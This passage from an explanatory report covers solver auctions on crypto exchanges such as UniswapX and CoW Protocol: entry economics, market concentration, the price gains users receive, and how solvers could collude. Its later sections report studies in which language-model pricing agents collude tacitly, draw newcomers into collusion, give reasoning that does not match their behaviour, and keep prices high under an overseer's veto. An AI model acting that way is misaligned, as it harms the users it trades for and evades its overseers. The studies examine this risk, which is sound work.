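In the sale of 1 ETH, the user depends on competition between solvers to get more than 1,990 USDC. A solver that can get 2,004 USDC will pay close to that if a rival can get 2,003, but it has little reason to pay much more than 1,993 if that is the most any rival can get. The user's price therefore depends mainly on the second-best solver. Chitra and colleagues modelled how many solvers would enter such a market and how they would bid, and later studies measured the prices users received.

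### How rivals affect a bid

The model starts with one order in a Dutch auction, the format UniswapX uses. Solvers don't know their rivals' plans, so each must decide how much less to offer than it could afford, just as it would in a first-price auction with secret bids. Economists call this reduction bid shading.

Suppose public market makers would pay 1,990 USDC for the ETH. Let v be the extra amount that a solver could get, k the number of rivals, and F(x) the probability that a given rival's extra amount is below x. In equilibrium, where no solver can gain by changing its own bid, the solver with the largest v wins. A solver with v therefore wins with probability F(v)ᵏ, and its expected profit is

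S(v, k) = ∫₀ᵛ F(x)ᵏ dx

To see why, suppose a solver's extra amount rises from x to x + dx. If it leaves its bid alone, it earns dx more whenever it wins, which happens with probability F(x)ᵏ. Adding up these gains from 0 to v gives the integral. Dividing by the chance of winning gives the solver's profit when it wins, so its best bid is

bid = v − S(v, k) / F(v)ᵏ

If every extra amount between 0 and 20 USDC is equally likely, this simplifies to v × k/(k + 1). A solver that can get 2,004 USDC has v = 14. With one rival it bids 7, so the user receives 1,997 USDC if that bid wins. With nine rivals it bids 12.60, so the user receives 2,002.60 USDC if that bid wins.

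A firm deciding whether to compete doesn't yet know its v, so it needs the average profit over all possible values. The gain at x counts only if the solver's own amount turns out to be above x, which has probability 1 − F(x). The average is therefore

S(k) = ∫ F(x)ᵏ (1 − F(x)) dx

Chitra and colleagues solve this for several distributions. For extra amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1, it equals 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), or 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)). For an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, in which small amounts are common and large ones increasingly rare, substituting y = F(x) turns it into (1/λ) ∫₀¹ yᵏ dy, or 1/((k + 1)λ). In USDC, with an even spread from 0 to 20 or an exponential distribution with a mean of 10:

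| Rivals | Bid when v = 14, even spread | Average profit, even spread | Average profit, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 10.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 12.60 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

Solvers' profits fall faster when prices are evenly distributed, because the best price has a ceiling and the top two prices both get close to it as more solvers compete. When prices are exponentially distributed, the average gap between the best and second-best solver stays the same however many compete, so each solver earns less only because it wins less often.

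### Why few solvers enter

Building and running a solver costs money before it wins anything. In the model, n firms could enter. Each knows its own entry cost but not how many rivals it will face, and enters if its expected profit covers that cost.

Suppose entry costs are spread evenly between 0 and C. If k firms enter, they will be the cheapest k, and the most expensive of them will pay about C × k/n. Entry stops when this cost equals the expected profit. For large k, the two cases are approximately

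- exponential: 1/(kλ) = Ck/n, so k = √(n/(λC))
- even spread from 0 to 1: 1/k² = Ck/n, so k = (n/C)^(1/3)

If C and 1/λ are both 1, about 100 of 10,000 potential solvers become active when prices are exponentially distributed, and about 22 when they are evenly spread. If C were 100 times as high, the 100 would fall to 10. For any C, the share of solvers that enter shrinks towards zero as n grows.

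Chitra and colleagues describe this as restricted entry leading to oligopoly, but it needn't hurt the user much. With an even spread and k solvers, the user's average gain is (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the maximum, which is 91 per cent with 22 solvers, 50 per cent with three and 33 per cent with two. Users can therefore still be served well when only 22 of 10,000 potential solvers remain, but not when a market shrinks from five solvers to two.

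High participation doesn't guarantee a good price either. The model also covers price distributions with tails so heavy that their average is infinite, which means one solver occasionally has a price far better than anyone else's. Every solver then enters in the hope of being that one. But the winner only has to beat the runner-up, and in a simulation the user's average price fell to a tiny fraction of the average best price as the number of solvers grew. A few enormous prices dominate those averages, but the medians also show a poor result for the user: in a large auction, the median second-best price is about 40 per cent of the median best price.

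### When more solvers make prices worse

In another version of the model, solvers choose how much effort to put into searching for a good price. An effort of e works roughly like drawing e prices from a uniform distribution and keeping the best. With more rivals, each solver is less likely to win and so searches less, but the extra solvers usually more than make up for this.

They may not if solvers also get in each other's way. Several solvers looking for the same rarely traded token, for instance, might push up the cost of finding and holding it. Chitra and colleagues write each solver's search cost as α(k) × e²/2, where α(k) grows with the number of solvers, k. In equilibrium,

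α(k) × e × (1 + ek)² = 1

Their result depends on whether α grows faster than k as solvers join. If it grows more slowly, total effort ek rises and users gain. If it grows faster, total effort falls, and users lose once there are enough solvers.

The table applies these formulas to the sale of 1 ETH, with a maximum gain of 20 USDC and invented search costs. The costs are the same in both columns when there are two solvers. In the right-hand column, the cost of a given effort rises with the square of the number of solvers.

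| Solvers | User's average gain, no congestion | User's average gain, heavy congestion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 USDC | 13.8 USDC |
| 3 | 15.2 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 17.7 | 11.2 |

With heavy congestion, the user does best with three solvers. Chitra and colleagues claim that every added solver leaves the user worse off, but under their own formula the user can gain at first. With only one solver, the formula gives the user no improvement on the public price, so it never supports a monopoly.

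This argument supports limiting entry in some markets, but a platform could misuse it to justify a closed list of solvers. Applying it properly requires knowing how fast search costs rise with the number of solvers, which the paper doesn't measure. Congestion is probably mild for ETH and USDC, which trade in many large markets, and worse for obscure tokens.

The model also makes the strong assumptions that solvers draw their prices independently, that any of them can fill the whole order, and that nobody colludes. In practice, most solvers can see the price of ETH on the same large exchanges, so their prices should be closer together than independent draws, which would help the user. Real solvers also spread their entry costs over thousands of orders. The model is more useful for explaining why a market open to everyone might still end up with few competitors than for predicting how many.

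### How concentrated are the markets?

More than 2,000 blockchain addresses had filled orders on UniswapX by early 2024, most of them in its first months, but only 12 filled any in January 2024. According to Chitra and colleagues, the top three handled about 79 per cent of daily volume. The 12 active addresses are close to the cube root of 2,000, which is 12.6, but the match means little because one firm can use several addresses and Uniswap Labs controlled who could fill orders at the time.

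UniswapX became more concentrated after that. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, report that two trading firms, SCP and Wintermute, handled over 90 per cent of its volume in data up to February 2025. On 1inch Fusion, a similar service, three solvers handled 80 per cent. Volume on CoW Swap was more evenly divided, with Wintermute handling 25 per cent and the next five solvers about 10 per cent each.

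The most recent figures, which run to the end of March 2026, come from Zhang (2026), *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*. The paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal firms, so dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. In December 2025, CoW Protocol's index rose from 0.176 to 0.241, equivalent to a fall from 5.7 equal-sized firms to 4.1. UniswapX's index rose from 0.365 to 0.522, equivalent to a fall from 2.7 firms to 1.9.

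These numbers are a better measure of competition than a count of active solvers, which stayed at about 22 on CoW Protocol before and after December 2025 even as their shares became less equal. But market share is an imperfect measure too, since a solver that wins most auctions by a tiny margin may have almost no power over prices. *Combinatorial Auctions*, written before the reward change, provides more direct evidence. It reports that the gap between the winner and the runner-up exceeded the fixed reward cap then in force in only about 9 per cent of auctions. The runner-up was usually close behind in money terms, although on a small trade a gap below the cap could still be a large fraction of the order.

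### Do users get better prices?

To measure whether an auction helped, researchers have to estimate what the user would have received without it. Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024) did this in *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions* for trades between WETH and USDC in November and December 2023. Bachu and Wan worked at Uniswap Labs. For each trade, they used Uniswap's public routing software to find the best route through Uniswap's own pools, simulated that route at the end of the same block, and subtracted transaction costs.

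Users of the Uniswap app beat this baseline by an average of 4.6 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), and users of 1inch by 4.3. On a sale worth $2,000, 4.6 basis points is 92 cents. The averages cover every trade made through each app, including those sent to ordinary pools. The Uniswap app sends a trade to UniswapX only when solvers quote a better price, so looking at UniswapX trades alone would make the solvers look better than they are.

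Most of the gain came from solvers' access to more tokens than Uniswap's pools held. The averages give more weight to larger trades. For trades below about $25,000, the results were too noisy to show a reliable gain, so the study doesn't show whether someone selling 1 ETH was better off.

Yuminaga and colleagues covered three services and two pairs of tokens, using trades from 26 August 2023 to 5 February 2024. Besides WETH and USDC, they looked at WETH and PEPE, a token based on an internet meme. They compared each trade with selling everything through the largest single pool for that pair, at the prices when the block began:

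execution welfare = (solver's output − pool's output after costs) / pool's output after costs

They ran the comparison once for Uniswap's older v2 pools and once for its v3 pools, which let the people supplying tokens concentrate them near the current price. The results depended heavily on the pool:

| Trade | Compared with the v2 pool | Compared with the v3 pool |
|---|---|---|
| WETH and USDC, small | Very mixed; 1inch Fusion usually worse below 1 ETH | UniswapX about equal or worse below 5 ETH |
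| WETH and USDC, large | Better by 1 per cent or more; over 5 per cent on CoW Swap | Better by over 0.2 per cent on CoW Swap, up to 0.1 per cent on the others |
| WETH and PEPE, small | About equal, sometimes worse | Much better, often by over 5 per cent |
| WETH and PEPE, large | Better as size increases | The advantage shrinks towards zero |

For WETH and USDC, the typical solver trade did about as well as the v3 pool or slightly worse, and only CoW Swap consistently beat that pool. For PEPE, the v2 pool was harder to beat, because it held $10 million in tokens while the v3 pool shrank from $5 million to $2 million. On most small trades, a user who knew which pool was larger could have done about as well without a solver.

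A single pool is also an easy baseline to beat on a large trade, because ordinary routing software can split the order among several pools. Part of the gain attributed to solvers would therefore have been available without an auction. Bachu and colleagues use a baseline that can split orders among Uniswap's pools, and they estimate much smaller gains.

Some of the benefit also came from subsidies. Yuminaga and colleagues note that CoW Protocol was giving solvers about 16 million COW a year and 1inch about 10 million of its own tokens, which could help pay for better prices. Their data cover only filled orders and exclude the time users spent waiting. If solvers took profitable orders and left the others to expire, the measured benefit would overstate what a user could expect when placing an order.

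CoW Swap had the least concentrated market and the best results against the v3 pools, which fits the idea that competition helps users. But the services also differed in how they filled orders. More than 85 per cent of CoW Swap's volume went through automated market makers, while more than 85 per cent of UniswapX's came from trading firms' own holdings. Three services are too few to separate the effect of competition from the effects of this difference and the subsidies.

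*RediSwap* (Zhang, Yang and Zhang, 2024) offers another explanation for UniswapX's weaker results, arguing that its solvers have an incentive to fill at the user's limit without looking for the best price. This overstates the incentive when a rival might fill the order first, but the argument is stronger when only two firms are significant competitors.

The same paper gives some evidence that UniswapX's solvers could have paid users more. For sales between ETH and USDT, the price on Binance, a large conventional exchange, was usually better for the user than even the opening price of the UniswapX auction. A solver that filled an order immediately could still profit by trading on Binance, before trading costs and the risk of a price move. The paper also estimates that the market maker it proposes would have beaten UniswapX on 89 per cent of orders with no trading fee, but on only 40 per cent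 with a fee of 0.3 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is the fairer comparison because people who supply tokens to a pool normally expect to earn a fee.

### What happened when CoW DAO changed its rewards

CoW DAO's November proposal, *CIP-74*, took effect on 8 December 2025. It tied the cap on solver rewards to the protocol's fees and set a fee of 2 basis points on trades. At that rate, a $500,000 order brings in $100 in fees and a $2,000 order 40 cents. The new cap therefore made large orders more attractive to solvers and small orders less attractive.

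Zhang used the reform to test whether payment rules affect who wins, tracking solvers' daily shares of trading volume on Ethereum over 395 days. The largest shift in concentration, found by a search that did not use the reform's date, came on 12 December, and the largest shift in the top solver's share came on 10 December. UniswapX also became more concentrated that month, but its largest shift came on 31 December and involved a different firm.

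The effect depended on the size of the order:

| Order size | Change in concentration index | Same, without the largest solver |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | +0.025 | 0.000 |
| Over $100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Small orders became more evenly divided among solvers, while a few firms took more of the large ones. Zhang's explanation is that firms with a large stock of tokens gained most from the higher rewards because they can fill large orders cheaply. The market became less concentrated when measured by the number of trades instead of their value.

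The overall increase in concentration came almost entirely from one solver, Rizzolver. After adjusting for the earlier trend, Zhang estimates that the concentration index jumped by 0.055, or by 0.004 with Rizzolver excluded. Rizzolver might have improved its software or added capital in December for reasons unrelated to the reform.

The pattern by order size is better evidence because it remains when Rizzolver is excluded, but it isn't strong. Four groups can be ranked in 24 ways, so a steady rise from smallest to largest would happen by chance one time in 24. The fee also changed which orders reached the auction. In CoW Protocol's *CIP-74 Retrospective*, the core team reported that volume had fallen by more than it expected, partly because the fee drove away bots that traded on very thin margins. Losing those orders could have changed solvers' shares even if every solver had bid as before.

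On 3 February 2026, CoW Protocol cut the fee to 0.3 basis points for trades between tokens whose prices move together, such as two tokens pegged to the dollar. If higher rewards had caused the concentration, the concentration should then have fallen for large orders of those tokens. Zhang found a decrease but couldn't distinguish it from chance.

The study detected no change in the average price users received. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 7 basis points, or $1.40 on a $2,000 trade. Bachu and colleagues put the whole benefit of two auction-based apps at less than 5 basis points, so the reform could have cost users an amount equal to that benefit without the study detecting it.

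According to CoW Protocol, the fees its users paid rose from about 2 to 5.6 basis points of trading volume, though part of the increase may reflect the loss of low-fee trades. A rise of 3.6 basis points is too small for Zhang's method to detect reliably, so the study can't show that users were unharmed.

### Paying the runner-up

Small orders soon became a problem for solvers. In a forum discussion, *Second price auction is broken for small orders since CIP-74*, one participant said their solver was sometimes barely profitable while bringing CoW Protocol about 7 to 10 times as much revenue. According to *CIP-85*, the solver that settled the most small trades earned 3.3 ETH from them over about 12 weeks from early December, and would have earned 25.3 ETH under the proposed consistency rewards.

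The same participant objected to rewards for consistency, asking why an advanced solver should share its profits with others whose bids are low and perhaps impossible to carry out. Impossible bids deserve no reward, but a losing bid that the solver could carry out can still benefit the user. In the example at the start of this section, the solver that can get 2,004 USDC pays a good price only because another can get 2,003. If that rival leaves because second place earns nothing, the winner can pay the user about 10 USDC less.

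In Chitra and colleagues' terms, paying good runners-up raises the expected profit from entering, so more solvers can cover their costs. This seems a better use of subsidies than paying more to a solver that already wins easily, provided the protocol can verify that losing bids were real.

### Entrenched middlemen

Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn warned in 2023 that the move to intents could lead to the "entrenchment of rent-seeking middlemen". They worried about solvers and about the companies that run auctions and assemble blocks. Anyone who starts a new auction has to persuade users and wallet makers that it won't abuse their orders, which gives established names a large advantage. They observed that a few services, such as CoW Swap and Flashbots, already received most of the orders sent to such auctions.

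They also described how a dominant middleman could block better designs. Suppose a developer creates a new type of intent that works across several blockchains. If the company that handles most orders refuses to support it, users have to find and trust someone else before they can try it. The company has good reason to refuse, because the new type of intent competes with its own business.

On UniswapX, the warning about concentration has largely come true, although the high shares don't prove that the leading firms overcharge. On CoW Protocol, no solver's position looks secure. Blockworks reported that Barter, which it called CoW Swap's top solver, had bought a competitor's code and hoped to exceed a 50 per cent market share. After the December 2025 reform, Barter's average share fell by about 19 percentage points, according to Zhang, while Rizzolver, Kipseli and Tsolver gained.

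If Zhang is right about the cause, CoW DAO moved much of the market from some firms to others by changing a payment formula. That gives whoever writes the auction's rules more lasting power than the solvers have. A solver can lose its lead in a week, but a user who distrusts the auction itself has to switch to another service, and a new service faces the barrier of trust that Konstantopoulos and Kilbourn described.

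One of their suggested remedies was to let users fall back to ordinary transactions. The Uniswap app does this automatically when its pools offer a better price than solvers do. In Bachu and colleagues' sample, 16 per cent of the app's swaps went to the pools. The fallback limits what a dominant solver can take, because a solver that quotes a worse price than the pools loses the trade. This works well for a small sale of ETH, where the pools' price is hard to beat. For very large orders or obscure tokens, the pools' price may be so poor that a solver can beat it and still keep most of the gain.

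## Can solvers collude without breaking the constraint?

Competition protects the user only if solvers bid against each other. Suppose three solvers can sell the user's 1 ETH for 2,030, 2,020 and 2,010 USDC after costs. If they compete, the first has to pay slightly more than 2,020 to win, so the user receives about 2,020 USDC and the solver keeps about 10. If the other two agree to hold back, the first can bid 1,990 and keep 40. The settlement contract would accept either trade, because both give the user at least the signed minimum.

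Economists call such a group of bidders a ring. *Economic DAO Governance* (2024) summarises the textbook theory, in which the member with the highest value is the only one to bid and shares the extra profit with the others to keep them in the group. Here the extra profit is 30 USDC, and all of it comes from the user.

A benchmark price limits the user's loss. If the protocol also requires solvers to pay at least 2,005 USDC, the price public market makers would have paid, the loss falls from 30 to 15.

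| | User receives | Winner keeps | Meets the 1,990 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2,020 | 10 | Yes |
| Ring | 1,990 | 40 | Yes |
| Ring with a benchmark of 2,005 | 2,005 | 25 | Yes |

On CoW Protocol, a ring could in principle take its profit from the protocol instead. CoW DAO bases the winner's reward on the gap between the winning score and the next-best score, and the next-best score is zero if no other solver bids. Without a cap, the first solver could pay the user the full 2,030 USDC and collect a reward of 40 USDC. The cap limits the reward to about 0.20 USDC on an order this small. This protects the protocol, but the ring then has more to gain by underpaying the user.

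### What holds a ring together

Every member has a reason to cheat. The second solver could bid 1,991, win the order and keep 29 USDC. No court would enforce the ring's agreement, so the threat of losing future profits has to deter members from cheating.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models collusion with two sellers who charge a high price until one of them cuts it, and who compete from then on. This arrangement lasts only if the sellers care enough about later profits and can tell when one of them has cheated.

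The same reasoning applies to the three solvers. Suppose they meet on one order after another, and each is equally likely to have the best, middle or worst route. In the ring, each earns 40 USDC on a third of the orders, or 13.33 on average. Under competition, each earns 10 on a third of them, or 3.33 on average. The end of the ring therefore costs a member 10 USDC per order. A member with the 2,020 route can gain almost 30 by cheating once. If δ is the value today of 1 USDC earned on the next order, cheating doesn't pay when

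30 ≤ 10 × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.75

Ignoring interest, the ring holds if its members expect to meet on at least three more orders. Established solvers meet on thousands.

Slow detection makes a ring less stable. If the others needed ten orders to notice, the cheat could win all ten and earn an average of 16.67 USDC more on each, so it would take the threat of losing about 17 later orders to deter it. But detection is fast on a blockchain, because each settlement shows who won and what the user received. The first solver would know within seconds that someone had bid 1,991. If the protocol also publishes losing bids, members can check that everyone held back as promised.

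A ring also needs to know which member has the best route, and members may lie about that. It can avoid the problem by dividing the market, with one member taking ETH orders and another trades between dollar tokens. That would be hard to distinguish from honest specialisation. In Blockworks' *Barter buys rival solver codebase to expand CoW Swap dominance*, the head of the solver Barter says that different teams already win different kinds of order, some because they are good at rarely traded pairs and others because they hold private stock.

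### One owner behind several solvers

A firm that runs several solvers doesn't need an agreement to stop them from competing with each other. If one firm owns both the 2,030 and the 2,020 solver, its only rival is the one with 2,010. The user then receives about 2,010 USDC, 10 less than before, although three solvers still appear to be competing. If the firm owns all three, the user receives 1,990.

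A merger between solvers can have the same effect as collusion, but it happens openly. When Barter bought a competitor's code, the CoW team told Blockworks that it wasn't the team's role to dictate how the market should consolidate.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much duplicate identities can distort a count of competitors. It studies a different Ethereum auction, where firms called builders bid to add their block of transactions to the ledger. According to the available labels, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators on one day. Grouping them by operator raised the concentration index from 0.0655 to 0.2277, equivalent to a fall from about 15 equal-sized firms to about four. Running several identities is legal and common in that auction. If solver firms do the same, the usual figures understate how concentrated solver markets are.

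### Has it happened?

No public case appears to establish collusion between solvers. CoW DAO's two slashing votes both followed hacks. Chitra and colleagues worried that weak competition on UniswapX was costing users money, but two dominant firms can charge more than they could in a crowded market, even without an agreement.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that solvers don't collude. A user who receives 1,990 USDC can't tell that 2,020 was possible, and automatic checks would flag the trade only if the price also fell below a benchmark. CoW DAO's list of offences doesn't include agreements between solvers, although its general ban on intentional harm to users would cover them.

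Bidding on CoW Protocol provides some indirect evidence against a large ring. The runner-up's bid is usually close to the winner's, whereas members of a simple ring would stay out or bid much lower. However, a careful ring could have its members submit losing bids just below the winner's, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Solvers may be able to collude without their operators planning it. In the experiment that most later research starts from, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two sellers set prices with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each one. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that they still arrived at prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished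 it for a while, and then both returned to the high price. Economists call this tacit collusion because the parties never make an agreement.

Lee uses the same measure of collusion as the original experiment:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a single owner of all the firms could.

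Q-learning may pose little risk of collusion in solver auctions. It can need hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to reach high prices, and its results depend on the market. In the original experiment, the products differed slightly, so a seller with a higher price kept some customers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested conventional learning programs in a market where the lowest price wins every customer, much as the best bid wins a whole order. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings were close to the competitive price.

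Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market from the 2020 experiment. Each agent saw both sellers' last 100 prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

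The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. When the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales volume, agents charged an average of 1.69. Agents without the reminder charged more and earned close to monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues repeated the version without the reminder in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, and the average price was 1.79.

They also tested why the GPT-4 agents kept prices high. The agents' plans rarely mentioned price wars, but 221 of the 239 sentences that did were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next round. The agent then set a substantially higher price, so trying to avoid price wars was at least part of the reason for the high prices.

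### Language models in auctions

Fish and colleagues' auction experiment is closer to what solvers do. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Under full competition, each would bid the item's whole value and earn nothing. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often each earned 0.6 per cent of the value on average, while agents reminded that lower bids bring higher profits each earned 11.5 per cent. The second reminder therefore left the seller with about 77 per cent of the item's value instead of about 99. In a solver auction, the user is in the seller's position, and one sentence in the solvers' instructions could similarly reduce what the user receives.

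Bichler and colleagues found that the information agents receive also matters. In one set-up, language models saw the raw list of recent prices, including their rival's, and chose a new price every round. They kept prices high even when the lowest price won every customer. In the other, models received summaries of their own profits and updated their strategy every 25 rounds. These models moved towards competition when they faced each other. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much hiding rivals' prices would reduce collusion on its own.

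In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five model buyers and five model sellers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $100 to buyers and $80 to sellers, which made $90 the competitive price. The average price was $87.71 when sellers couldn't message each other and $90.52 when they could, a difference small enough to be chance, though messaging did lead sellers to try to coordinate more often. The price rose much more, to $96.26, when sellers got a message from the chief executive threatening to shut down those that didn't keep their margins healthy. A warning that a regulator was reading their messages lowered the price to $86.24, but when sellers got both the threat and the warning, the price was $96.16. The threat apparently influenced the sellers more than the warning did.

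Results also depend on how many agents compete and which model they use. Keppo and colleagues ran agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model:

| Agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

This suggests that a market with five real competitors is fairly safe, but Lee got a different result with other models. In markets of four sellers using the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and sellers using a small Gemini model captured 72 per cent. DeepSeek sellers captured 24 per cent, and sellers using a small GPT model captured none because they raised prices so far above the monopoly level that they lost customers. Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Of the mixed markets, only the one with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average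 single-model market.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found few studies of agents trading with each other in live markets. The simulated agents also had an easier task than solvers do, because they faced the same costs and customers for many rounds. Solvers handle orders that differ in tokens, amounts and routes, which makes it harder to settle on a common price.

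A language model is also more likely to write a solver's bidding rules than to choose each bid, since solvers have only seconds to respond, but this doesn't remove the risk of collusion. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people and language models designed complete pricing rules before each game began. The rules written by one model, GLM-5 with reasoning turned on, led to higher prices than in any of the human groups.

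### Solvers built on the same model

Two firms might build solvers on the same language model and end up bidding alike. This would hurt the user even if neither firm held back on purpose, because a second bid is useful only when it sometimes beats the first. Xu and colleagues give an example in which two bids are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The better bid averages 2/3 if the two are independent, but only 1/2 if they are always identical.

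To see whether this happens, they had 20 models bid in simulated auctions, each under three sets of instructions. They then removed the part of each bid that the order's features could explain and measured the correlation between the remainders. It was 0.053 between two agents using the same model and 0.0001 between agents using different models.

A correlation of 0.053 would do little harm. If two solvers' bids are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the second solver improves the best bid by σ√((1 − ρ)/π) on average. With ρ = 0.053, that is less than 3 per cent below what an independent solver would add. The correlation also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. It was 0.053 at a temperature of 0.3, but Xu and colleagues detected none at 1.0, which Lee reports as the default for four large providers.

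Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, describe how the problem could grow. In their model, two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or low price, and the provider later retrains it on the results. Suppose each seller earns 3 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If the prices differ, the low-price seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

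But suppose the language model leans towards high prices half the time, and each answer matches its current leaning with probability 0.9. The two sellers then get the same answer 82 per cent of the time. Sellers told to charge the high price earn an average of

0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73

while those told to charge the low price earn

0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 2.27

High prices look more profitable in the records, so retraining pushes the model further towards them. In this example, that can happen only if the model's answers match its leaning more than about 79 per cent of the time. Firms tend to choose low temperatures for pricing because they want consistent answers, and low temperatures make a match more likely. The result is purely theoretical and depends on the provider retraining on the sellers' own profits.

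Two solvers with the same model may miss the same route without any agreement or threat of punishment, whereas a ring member bids low because it expects to gain later. A third solver that finds the route can win the order without starting a price war. Using a variety of models would reduce accidental similarity, but it would not break up a ring whose members had agreed to bid low.

### Hiding bids and minimum prices

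CoW DAO already hides bids until the auction deadline, which makes collusion riskier for a small group because it has to guess what outsiders will bid. *Prooφ* (2024), which designs a market for cryptographic proofs, similarly concludes that colluders can be sure of a profit only if they know everyone else's bids. A ring that includes every serious bidder already knows them. *Credit Limits beyond Full Collateralization in Decentralized Micropayments* (2026) proposes a loan auction with sealed bids and acknowledges that a large enough coalition could still raise interest rates.

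Hiding the results as well would make it harder for a ring to catch members who cheat on it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one of two agents less data about its rival's past prices cut the price increase from 22 to 7 per cent. But honest solvers also learn from past results, and the public needs them to check that the auction was fair. Settlement on an open blockchain reveals the winner and the price anyway.

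Another option is a secret reserve price, a minimum higher than the signed 1,990 that solvers can't see. Suppose the protocol picks it at random between 1,990 and 2,020 USDC. If the ring's best solver bids b, its expected profit is

(2,030 − b) × (b − 1,990)/30

This is highest at b = 2,010. The ring would therefore pay 20 USDC more than without the reserve, but a third of the orders would go unfilled. If the solvers competed, they would bid about 2,020 and fill every order, so the reserve would cost the user nothing.

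In practice, an unfilled order goes into the next auction, so a ring could raise its bid slightly each time until it found the reserve. Someone also has to keep the reserve secret. The founder of Velora, another trading service, told Blockworks that solver auctions generally choose their winners on a central server. Such a server could store the reserve, but anyone with access could leak it to a ring.

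### Outside prices and new solvers

A ring of solvers could lower the reference price in CoW Protocol's newer auction by bidding 1,990 on everything. A benchmark from public market makers is more useful against a ring because it doesn't depend on solvers' honesty. This is another reason to keep the fixed list of public sources, despite its faults.

One independent solver can reduce the user's loss even more. If it can get 2,015 USDC for the ETH, the ring has to pay about 2,015 to win, and the user's loss falls from 30 USDC to 5. The ring's large profits also give new solvers a reason to enter. CoW DAO makes entry harder by vetting solvers and requiring bonds, but it might be able to relax these requirements if each solver had its own settlement contract and could no longer steal from a shared one.

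A ring could also invite the newcomer to join. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), researchers replaced one of two colluding language models. The remaining agent continued to collude, and if the original reward was still available, it drew the newcomer in, even when the newcomer was a different model. Erasing the agents' memories ended the collusion, but erasing only part of them often didn't. Barring one solver from a ring may therefore achieve little if the others stay. *Toward a General Model for Proposer Selection Mechanism Design*, a post about choosing who proposes Ethereum's blocks, argues that perhaps no auction design can fully prevent collusion.

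### Looking for collusion in the data

An investigator could look for solvers whose bids move together. Xu and colleagues prove that checking each bidder separately isn't enough. Two bidders could base part of their bids on the same secret random number, drawn afresh for each auction. Each bidder's record would then look exactly like an honest competitor's, however much data the investigator had, and the investigator could find the link only by comparing the two.

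Looking for collusion by comparing bidders produces many false alarms. In 24 days of data from Ethereum's block auction, ordinary pairs of bidders were so similar that a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could flag only pairs with correlations above a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. Collecting more data didn't help, because the similarity was real. The most suspicious pairs were single operators running two identities. Comparing solvers would probably produce false alarms too, since honest solvers read the same market makers' prices and often find the same routes.

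Xu and colleagues therefore suggest counting independent owners instead of trying to prove collusion. Similar bids can help identify shared ownership. Their measure ranked a pair of identities with a shared operator above a pair without one about 95 per cent of the time, although the uncertainty range was 75 to 99 per cent. CoW DAO could also ask solvers to disclose their owners when they apply. This would take little effort, but it would reveal shared ownership only if firms told the truth or left some other trace.

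High prices aren't proof of collusion either. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found similar prices in markets where agents punished rivals for competing and in one where some agents had market power because of the grid's layout. Telling the two causes apart required experiments, such as checking whether the others retaliated when one agent changed its bid, and whether prices fell when agents stopped taking the future into account. An investigator could run such tests on a solver's software only with access to its private code.

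*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that when a language model chooses the bids, inspecting its written reasoning can't reliably detect collusion. According to the finance survey, the most collusive model in that study openly stated an intent to cooperate, but its reasoning didn't match its behaviour. The model whose reasoning was most accurate still charged more than the competitive price. Direct intervention has had mixed results. When Anto and Vazquez let an overseer veto prices in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Claude Sonnet 4 moved to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every kind of oversight they tried.

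### What the law can reach

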